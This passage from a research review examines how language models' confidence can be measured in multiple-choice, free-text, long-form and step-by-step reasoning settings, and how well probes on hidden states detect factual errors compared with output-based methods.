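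The definitions widen that gap, because a fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests but counted as recalled only if it passed all four. Even so, the results suggest that whether a model fails to write an answer often depends on how the question is asked. Hidden states may still add information beyond what output-based methods capture, especially about answers that a model almost never samples. To measure how much, researchers would have to train the output-based methods as thoroughly as the probe and give both the same candidate answers.

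## Does confidence mean the same thing in both formats?

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four measurements: the probability a model gives to an option, a number it states, agreement among its sampled answers, and the output of a probe. These often give different results for the same answer. An option's probability, the usual measure in multiple-choice experiments, has no direct counterpart in free text, so studies that compare the two formats usually have to change the measure too.

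### One question, several confidences

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia and list four lettered options. If zᵢ is the logit for letter i, the model's confidence in that option is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the four letters. Say this gives 0.60 for Canberra and 0.40 for Sydney. Now we remove the options, and the model writes one of five replies:

| Reply | Probability |
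|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.30 |
| "Canberra." | 0.25 |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.15 |
| "The capital is Sydney." | 0.10 |

The most likely reply is "Sydney.", but the most likely answer is still Canberra, because the probabilities of all the wordings that mean Canberra add up to 0.60. A real model has far too many possible wordings for us to list and add up.

Length causes another problem. If every token in a 20-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the reply's total probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, but its average per token is 0.9. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right, since much of the uncertainty may be about phrasing. Researchers face the same choice between total and average in multiple choice when they score the full text of each option instead of its letter. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tried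 both and found that the total was often more useful on TruthfulQA, although averaging is common. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) restricts its calibration tests to multiple choice partly because confidence in open answers depends so much on the method.

Agreement among samples is the closest substitute. If six out of ten replies mean Canberra, the confidence is 0.6, however the model words them. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses this approach for five commercial models and reports that it works better than stated confidence. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), models without instruction training are well calibrated in this sense. However, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that existing measures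 of this kind were systematically miscalibrated on short answers, though adjusting a single number that rescales the logits helped.

Agreement among replies also fails as a measure of confidence when a question has several right answers. Ten replies to "Name an Australian city" could all be different and all be right. In an example from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), this variety lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 with no change in accuracy. The problem doesn't appear in multiple-choice questions with one right option.

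Researchers can collect a model's self-reported scores and probe scores in both formats, but the best question to ask the model may depend on the format. *CritiCal* (2025) asked five models either how confident they were in a particular answer or how uncertain they were about the question as a whole. Stated confidence was better calibrated in multiple choice, and stated uncertainty was better calibrated on open questions. *CritiCal* suggests that listed options let a model judge one answer by eliminating others. This seems plausible, but the two formats also came from different benchmarks, which could explain some of the difference.

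### The effect of how one asks

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and probes on questions that models answered in their own words. It used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of questions, three on facts and three on maths, for a total of 30 combinations with 500 questions each.

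The researchers asked for the model's confidence in three ways. The model gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chose whether to answer or pass. In the third, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If all three reflected the same confidence, they should rank the questions similarly, so the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and passing, and 0.25 between labels and passing.

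One reason is that the numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or above. But the models' choices also contradicted their numbers. If p is the chance of being right, answering beats passing when

p − 2(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above 2/3. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

Smaller changes in how confidence is requested also affect the scores. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative scores than the usual 0 to 100. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a measure of the stability of stated confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913 when the request for confidence itself changed. This effect is much milder than the one Ghosh and colleagues found, perhaps because their three formats differed more and their models were small.

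The wording may also affect the output more than the process that produces it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the ten components of Qwen2.5-3B that contributed most to inflated confidence on factual questions. Six to eight of them stayed in the top ten under each of three rewordings.

#### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose 28% of a model's answers are right and it always reports 28% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate a single right answer from a wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into three parts:

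Brier score = calibration error − resolution + y(1 − y)

Here y is the share of answers that are correct. The first two terms come from grouping answers with similar confidence. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups. The model that always reports 28% scores zero on both.

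All three measures were available for 842 test questions from 10 of the 30 combinations:

| Measure | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because its resolution was about twice that of stated confidence. It also took about ten times as much compute. Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set, so some of the resolution in every row probably reflects differences in difficulty between the sets.

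The probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model's ten answers would vary more than usual. So they were probes for uncertainty, like those of Kossen and colleagues, rather than correctness. On factual questions they became informative about 7% of the way through the layers, compared with 28% for maths. But in 9 of the 11 factual combinations with a valid probe, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that early layer.

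The probe seems to do better at later layers. In all 11 combinations, its best layer beat the word-based classifier by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. Choosing the best of 21 layers on the same data favours the probe, but the results suggest that the model's processing adds information beyond the question's wording.

### Does stated confidence match internal confidence?

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons that include both formats. Thirty open models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight tasks with fixed options and two with free answers. On the fixed-option tasks, the question-level correlation between these ratings and the probability of the chosen option averaged only 0.135.

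For free answers, Zhang and colleagues had to switch to semantic entropy, computed from five samples. Across the ten instruction-trained Llama and Mistral models, stated confidence had an average correlation with low entropy of about 0.41 on trivia questions and 0.08 on questions about a passage in a running conversation. The trivia figure does not by itself show that stated confidence is more faithful in free generation, because they changed the internal measure and also averaged the stated confidence over five answers, which removes some noise.

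They also tried both internal measures on fixed-option tasks with Qwen2.5-14B. Stated confidence correlated positively with option probability in 15 of 16 settings, but its correlation with low entropy was generally weaker and often negative. This comparison is also confounded, because they collected stated confidence differently for the entropy measure. Still, it shows that a difference caused by changing the measure can be mistaken for one caused by changing the format.

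Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also shifted the ratings. On the fixed-option tasks, praise for the model's previous answers raised its average rating from 8.43 to 8.81, and criticism raised it to 8.61. Both roughly halved the correlation between the ratings and option probability, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.15.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If stated confidence is poor, training might improve it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK). The questions had 4 or 10 options and covered general science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first.

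Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. On topics kept out of training, the models' stated estimates correlated with this accuracy at 0.04 before training. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers then read the estimates from a probe instead of asking the models for a number.

They wanted to know what the models had learned, so they also computed output consistency:

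consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

On medical questions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were close to the training questions, whereas the medical test covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency there too.

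The models seem to have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question and, more generally, how consistent their answers are. Only the more general signal transferred, and it misses confident mistakes. This fits the results on short free answers, where probes also struggled with errors that a model repeats. But Yax and colleagues tested only fixed options, where consistency can be calculated exactly from a few probabilities, and they leave open-ended generation to future work.

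### Do models act on their confidence?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence. They changed hidden states and checked whether the model still chose to answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and each had four answer options plus a fifth that let the model abstain.

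For Gemma 3 27B, they saved hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They averaged these over 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and over 25 where the two were almost equally probable. They called the difference between these averages v. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so v should not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On 500 other questions, they pushed the hidden state at one layer along v or against it, a technique similar to the one in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Without a push, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

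The effect is large, but it is less clear that v represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by comparing the answers' probabilities with the probability of abstaining, so v may partly mean "pick one of the first four numbers, not the fifth". They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The 67% is weak evidence for their interpretation, because shifting probability away from abstaining is nearly the same as abstaining less.

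Two other results help their case. Option probabilities measured before the model had a chance to abstain predicted its later abstentions, in GPT-4o and three other models. GPT-4o also responded when told to abstain below a given level of confidence T. At a confidence of C per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when T was about

1.80 × C − 97.6

For C = 80, this puts the switch at 46, while the instructions would have put it at 80. The model was therefore much more cautious than instructed, but it did combine its confidence with the threshold.

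Whatever signal determined whether Gemma answered a question was a poor guide to correctness. As the push went from one extreme to the other, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A probe at the last prompt token predicted correctness with an AUROC of just 0.59.

In multiple choice, the signal also seems to depend on the options. Hidden states at the end of the question, before the options appeared, contained almost no information about the model's later confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did find a signal at the end of open questions, but it may come from a different computation.

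#### Confidence as willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed up on stated confidence. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, without knowing that they would later have to decide whether to show the answer to a user. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

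Across four models and two multiple-choice datasets, the gap for confidence stated in words ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. For option probabilities, the gap was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight cases.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model based its decision on that same estimate. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This supports the view that stated confidence partly reflects the model's willingness to stand by an answer.

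Stated confidence also tracked the decision more closely than correctness in four reasoning models, including on very hard questions with free-form answers. This is some of the best evidence that stated confidence behaves similarly in both formats.

### Where a stated number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used free answers in their main experiments. Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions, usually in a few tokens. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The model can't look ahead, so any confidence in the hidden state at the line break must have formed before the model read the request.

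They changed that hidden state in several ways:

| Change inside the model | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Push the state at the line break towards high or low confidence | Rose or fell, most strongly at layers 21–25 |
| Blank out the answer, then restore the original state at the line break | Dropped to the lowest category, then partly recovered |
| Insert the state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case, or the reverse | Moved towards the inserted state's level |
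| Stop the final token from reading the question and answer | No more change than in a control |
| Stop the final token from reading the line break | Up to about 21% of ratings changed, but only with a short prompt |

The same interventions at the token after the line break did almost nothing. Swapping states between two answers with similar confidence also had little effect, so the line break wasn't just passing on the content of the answer. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break made no difference, probably because the information had already spread to other tokens.

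Together, these results are strong evidence that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it and reuses that evaluation when asked for its confidence. The evaluation also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence did not predict correctness better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

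Token position matters when moving a probe between formats. Steering activations at the last token before the answer changed abstention in the four-option experiment but had no effect on stated confidence here. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments measured different behaviour. One likely reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice prompt already contains the candidate answers, while in free generation the model has nothing to evaluate until it has written something.

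Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern on maths and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern largely held in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering, but disrupting the line break alone had little effect there, apparently because the reasoning text contained copies of the information. A monitor for long outputs may therefore be able to read the information from several places, but researchers will find it harder to show which of them the model uses.

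### Free answers under announced stakes

Neither intervention study changed what a model writes freely. In the abstention experiment, the model's output was a digit from 1 to 5. In the trivia experiment, the answer was already fixed, and only the rating changed.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied free answers in *I-CALM*, but they changed only the prompt. Their models answered factual questions or said "I don't know", and stated their confidence. The prompt urged honesty and gave a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. Without these instructions, it answered 97% and got 53.3% of those wrong.

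The model therefore abstained more often where it was likely to be wrong. But for GPT-5 mini, keeping the same number of answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better, with 32.3% wrong. *I-CALM* did better for the other two models. Zong and colleagues didn't study the hidden states, so the results can't show which internal signal the models relied on.

A more direct experiment would push the hidden state towards low confidence just after a free answer and let the model keep writing. If the model uses its confidence at that point, it should qualify, correct or withdraw the answer more often. Neither intervention study tested this, or whether similar pushes affect which claims a model includes in a long text, when it rechecks a step of its reasoning, or when an agent stops to ask for help.

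## Does the signal hold in long texts?

Probes can detect many of the false details in long factual answers, and they beat measures based on output probabilities by a wider margin on long answers than on short ones. But they do clearly better when trained on long answers, and any capable model seems able to pick up much of the same information by reading the text.

### Dozens of claims in one answer

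A long answer about a scientist might get her birthplace right, her degree wrong and half of her publications right. If researchers label the whole answer wrong, they train the probe on many true statements labeled as false, and readers can't tell from a warning about the whole answer which details to check. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B for long answers with many specifics and found about 65 checkable details in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, judged on average 42 supported and 15 unsupported, and left 8 undecided.

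The details also depend on one another, because a model continues from everything it has already written. In the Qwen3 models that Chakrabarti (2026) tested in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors clustered more. Some clustering would occur even if earlier errors didn't cause later ones, since neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure matter. Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

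Prasad and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When their probes flagged a detail, the model reconsidered it separately, and the researchers inserted the correction or retraction into the answer before the model continued. Together with further training, this cut false details by 58%. Repairs to the flagged details accounted for only 13 of those percentage points, while 35 came from the inserted text's effect on the rest of the answer. Part of that effect may be that the model became more cautious, because its answers also contained fewer details (59 instead of 64).

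Errors that follow other errors are harder to detect from the output. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. The paper concludes that the model can't detect these later errors, but it tested only measures based on output probabilities, so hidden states might still reveal them. *IUQ* (2026) instead asks the model separate questions about each claim and checks whether the answers contradict the long text.

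### A label for every detail

Obeso and colleagues built their training data from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for detailed factual answers. They added about ten times as many new prompts on specialised topics, famous people, court cases and research literature. They also asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Each model then wrote answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, places, dates, figures and citations in each answer and searched the web for evidence. It judged each detail in context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery counted as an error. The researchers also treated details as false if Claude could not verify them. They discarded any extracted detail that didn't match the answer word for word, because Claude occasionally quoted text that wasn't in the answer.

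Half of the extracted details were no longer than five tokens, but some errors involve more than a single name or date. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though the academy is real, and in such cases Claude usually labelled the whole phrase.

Even in a short phrase, most tokens may be harmless. If "born in 2002" is wrong, only the last digits need to change. The training loss therefore combines a penalty for each token with a penalty for each detail:

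L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Here pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, yᵢ is the token's label, s is a detail, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as a score moves away from its label. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside a detail and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first, every token in a false detail should score high. By the end, one high-scoring token is enough, while every token in a true detail must still score low. This matches the highest-score rule the researchers use to test a finished probe.

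They trained two versions. The linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. The other version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers, and so alters the hidden states that the probe reads. The linear probe is therefore better evidence of what the original model computes. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | LongFact | Medical answers (HealthBench) | Short trivia answers |
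|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 |
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 |

Neither probe had trained on the medical prompts, so the signal carries over to new subjects when the answers remain long.

For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.938 to 0.918), but the probe beat the best baseline on LongFact (0.854 to 0.760). One reason may be that output uncertainty is a weaker sign of error in long texts. To compute semantic entropy, the researchers cut the answer off just before a detail and sampled ten continuations. After "Her awards include", those could name ten different awards that she really won, so entropy would be high even though every continuation was correct. The trivia test was also unusually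 easy, since it included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or never.

These scores pool details from a thousand LongFact answers, so AUROC almost always compares details from different answers. As with easy and hard questions, a probe could score well by detecting topics the model often gets wrong. Its AUROC was similar for dates, people and organisations, so it isn't just detecting risky types of detail. But Obeso and colleagues don't report an AUROC within individual answers, which is needed to judge how well a probe can locate errors.

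### From short answers to long ones

Short answers take much less work to label than long texts, so it would help if a probe trained on short answers also worked on long texts. To test this, Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, some using only trivia answers and others using only LongFact answers.

The probes trained on long answers did well in both settings. On trivia, they scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia. The trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers. Training them on more trivia examples improved them but didn't close the gap.

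A loss of 0.10 is serious because the linear probe's main result on LongFact was 0.854 for this model, so a probe that is 0.10 worse would score about 0.75, roughly the same as perplexity. The comparison is inexact because the main probe had a larger and more varied training set. Still, it suggests that a probe trained on short answers ranks details in long texts much better than chance, which passes the transfer test, but may fail the added-value test.

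The choice of trivia questions may have contributed to the loss. The set included only questions that the model always or never got right, so a probe could succeed by recognising which questions the model can answer. In a long text, the probe instead has to judge many details that all follow from the same prompt. The loss may also have arisen because the hidden states carry information about earlier statements, as Azaria and Mitchell warned. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

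These results also don't test multiple choice, because the model wrote the trivia answers in its own words. For a probe trained on option letters, the length would change in the same way, and the task would also change from choosing an answer to writing one. It would be surprising if the probe's score fell by less than 0.10, but these results can't confirm that.

New probes trained on long answers, by contrast, work well. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for three other models on just 2,000 long answers each, and these scored 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact.

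### Missed errors and lost answers

In Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers, the probe with adapters catches 72% of false details and the linear probe catches 65%, at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of true ones. At the 72% rate, an answer like Gemma's, with 42 supported details and 23 unsupported or undecided ones, would get about 17 correct warnings and 4 false alarms, and about 6 errors would be missed. The warnings could help a human fact-checker, but they don't make the text reliable.

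Errors in the labels make these figures less certain. In the test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them. It did not extract the rest, so equivalent errors in real answers would be missing from the probe's score. Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered details, which is a bigger problem for the AUROC. If Claude labels 35% of all details false, about the share in Gemma's answers, and its false alarms are random, then more than a third of the details labelled false would be true, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.82.

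The probes scored higher than that. Either Claude made fewer mistakes on the LongFact answers than in the test, or the probes partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes. The second is plausible because a true but obscure detail is hard to confirm by web search, and the probed model may also assign it low confidence.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model mid-answer and make it abstain whenever a token scored above 0.5. They tested this on SimpleQA, whose questions need only short answers. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider the loss of half the right answers too large for practical use.

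The same rule would not work for long answers. If each of 42 true details has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one stops the answer is 1 − 0.9⁴², or about 99%. A monitor for long texts has to mark or repair individual details instead of stopping the whole answer.

Prasad and colleagues built a monitor with one probe to find the details in a text and another to judge them. The judging probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on answers where Gemini had already marked the details. In live use, the monitor had to find the details itself, in text from a further-trained model. There, 85% of its warnings were right, but it caught only 56% of the errors.

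### Reading another model's text

If a probe detects a model's awareness of gaps in its own knowledge, it should work much better on that model's text than on other models' text. Obeso and colleagues ran five models on one another's texts and applied each model's probe, this time with adapters. AUROCs on other models' texts were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own.

A model processing another model's text has no access to the hidden states that produced it, so it can only compare the text with what it has learned. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes found errors more easily in text from smaller models, perhaps because text from larger models includes true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned. The signal looks more like a general sense of factuality, limited by what the model has learned, than self-knowledge. Probes did slightly better on a model's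 own text, which could reflect some self-knowledge, although models trained on similar data may also share many of the same gaps.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fed answers from six models, including GPT-4, to a separate "observer" model. They trained a linear probe on the observer's hidden states, averaged over the answer, to detect whether the answer contained anything that the supplied documents didn't support. Across four observers, the AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.879 to 0.894, and removing one of the six models' answers from the training data lowered it by only about 0.02. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes had done no better than guessing on the same benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, so these results show that one failed probe is weak evidence that hidden states lack the information.

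This task is easier in one respect, because the observer can check the answer against the documents and doesn't need to remember facts. The score also covers the whole answer, so it doesn't locate the error. Error rates ranged from about 10% for some writers to more than 50% for others, so recognising a weak writer's style could raise the pooled AUROC.

Asking the observers directly whether an answer contained unsupported material gave only 0.418 to 0.728. Hidden states can therefore contain much more information than a model's yes/no answer, even about text the model didn't write. Adding them to a fine-tuned detector that reads only the text raised its AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924. But the observer's hidden states are computed from the same text, so this gain comes from extracting more information from the text, not from access to how the answer was produced.

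### Probes and fine-tuned detectors

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors on claims from Llama 3 8B's LongFact answers in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. They split each answer into single claims, labelled these with the help of Google Search, and put each claim into a prompt that asked whether it was true or false. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and on false ones, so guessing gives 50%. When tested on biographies, the trained detectors had seen only LongFact claims.

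| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for "True" or "False" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Ask for reasoning first | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Probe (small neural network) | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.1% | 74.7% |

Adding explanations and related questions to the fine-tuning data raised LongFact accuracy to 79.6%. The test set contained only a few hundred claims, so gaps of one or two points mean little. When the subject changed, the probe lost its advantage over asking the model a plain true/false question. Asking the model to reason first required no training and did as well as ordinary fine-tuning. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned detectors often do well in narrow domains but struggle on new kinds of text, where prompts with reasoning are more robust.

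The gap between probes and fine-tuned models was smaller in *SIRIN* (2026). Probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states located errors in other models' text with an AUROC of up to 0.760, compared with 0.758 for a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) report that a non-linear probe beat a linear one on LongFact, scoring 0.953 against 0.902. Their table lists identical values for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures, so these figures are weak evidence.

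Obeso and colleagues had much less success with direct questions than Qin and colleagues did. When they asked Llama models whether a sentence in the models' previous reply contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones, and fine-tuning barely helped. Qin and colleagues showed the model each claim by itself, which may explain the difference. A sentence in a long answer fits with the surrounding text, including any earlier mistakes, but the model has to judge an isolated claim against what it remembers. Splitting a long text into true/false questions may therefore be an easier way to use a fixed-format signal than applying a fixed-format probe directly to the text.

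## Does the signal hold in step-by-step reasoning and code?

Probes can predict whether a worked solution will be right, and they are most accurate near the final answer. Earlier in the solution, much of what they detect seems to be the difficulty of the question.

A reader can check the claims in a long factual answer one by one, whereas the steps of a solution all lead to a single result. At every step, the probe's label is whether the final answer was right. Early in the reasoning there is no answer yet, so the probe has to predict whether the eventual answer will be right. Later, the text may already contain the answer, and the probe can evaluate it instead.

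A signal that seems to predict whether an answer will be correct may instead reflect an answer the model has already written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied a small "looped" model, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The study first read the hidden states just before the final answer line in logic problems, but a later audit showed that 56% of the solutions had already stated the correct conclusion by then. In school maths problems, the study had cut the text at the first appearance of the correct number if that came before the answer line, so the label helped determine where the text ended. The study therefore moved its main test to the first 48 tokens and excluded solutions that had already stated an answer by then.

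### From numbered steps to a free layout

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested whether probes trained on one layout of reasoning work on another. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems (GSM8K) with a prompt that made it label each step "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and put a marker before the final answer. The probes read the token just before each step label or answer marker. The researchers then dropped the layout instructions and asked the model only to think step by step. It still used "Step" labels in 64.5% of its solutions. The rest were written as paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or one solid block.

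The researchers trained two kinds of probe and tested both on the free layouts. The first kind, which identifies the step the model has reached, had an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.93 at the best layer and did about as well on solutions without "Step" labels. This is less impressive than it looks, because each probe only separates one step from all the others. A solution has roughly five steps plus the answer, so a probe that always output "not this step" would be right about 80% of the time, unless the researchers balanced the test examples. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 0.59, though, so some of the structure probably carries over.

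The second kind predicts whether the final answer will be right, and it transferred much less well:

| Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, numbered steps (as in training) | 0.87 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500), numbered steps | 0.73 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), numbered steps | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, free layout | 0.60 |

Letting the model lay out its solutions freely hurt the correctness predictor more than switching from school maths to exam questions in law or medicine. Sun and colleagues suggest that the predictor depends on the kinds of errors a model makes in a particular task, but the first and last rows use the same task. A more likely cause is that the predictor reads the state just before the answer marker, and free solutions have no fixed marker. The paper doesn't report training a new predictor on free layouts, so the signal may still exist at another token or along another direction.

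Within the fixed layout, late steps were far more informative than early ones, with average AUROCs across layers of about 0.83 and 0.63. The late predictor also beat the number of steps (0.649) and a set of features based on output probabilities (0.765). But the model attempted each problem only once, so differences in problem difficulty could explain some of the late predictor's lead.

### Before the answer exists

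He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, removed that explanation by sampling 32 solutions to every question. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from 15% of the way through the solutions, then scored it both across questions and among solutions to the same question. The table shows averages over four models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The logic task comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests.

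| Probe | Comparison | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the way through | Across questions | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 15% of the way through | Within a question | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Just before the answer | Within a question | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Last phase, trained within questions | Within a question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

At 15%, nearly all of the signal disappears when the comparison is limited to answers to the same question. The exception is a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.63 across GSM8K questions and 0.62 within individual questions.

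A second test supports the same interpretation. He et al. cut GSM8K solutions short, added "The answer is" and had the model complete the sentence 128 times. Early in the solution, almost none of the completions were right, although a probe could already predict final correctness well, so the probe was not detecting an answer the model could already give. This agrees with Bulut, who reconstructed an early-reasoning probe from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) and found no within-problem signal.

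The last row of the table uses a different training method. It pairs a right and a wrong solution to the same question at a similar stage, and minimises

L = −Σ log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻))

where s is a linear score and h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states from the right and wrong solutions. Suppose each state is a part q that comes from the question plus a part a that comes from the attempt. Then the difference in scores is w·(q + a⁺) − w·(q + a⁻) = w·(a⁺ − a⁻). The question cancels out, so the probe can't lower its loss by learning which questions are hard. The method improved on the ordinary pre-answer probe in most settings. Some of its success may come from detecting unfinished work, because the researchers counted any solution without a readable answer as wrong.

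#### A signal that tracks haste

The looped-model study is the main evidence that an early signal can distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same question. Its probe picked the right solution in 74% of 73 pairs (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%), about as often as a classifier given only the text.

The timing of the answer seems to explain most of this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* scored a larger set of 237 pairs, and in 185 of them the wrong solution reached its answer before the right one did. The probe picked the right solution in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. Almost all of the answers came after the 48 tokens, so the probe must have detected early signs that a solution would reach its answer quickly.

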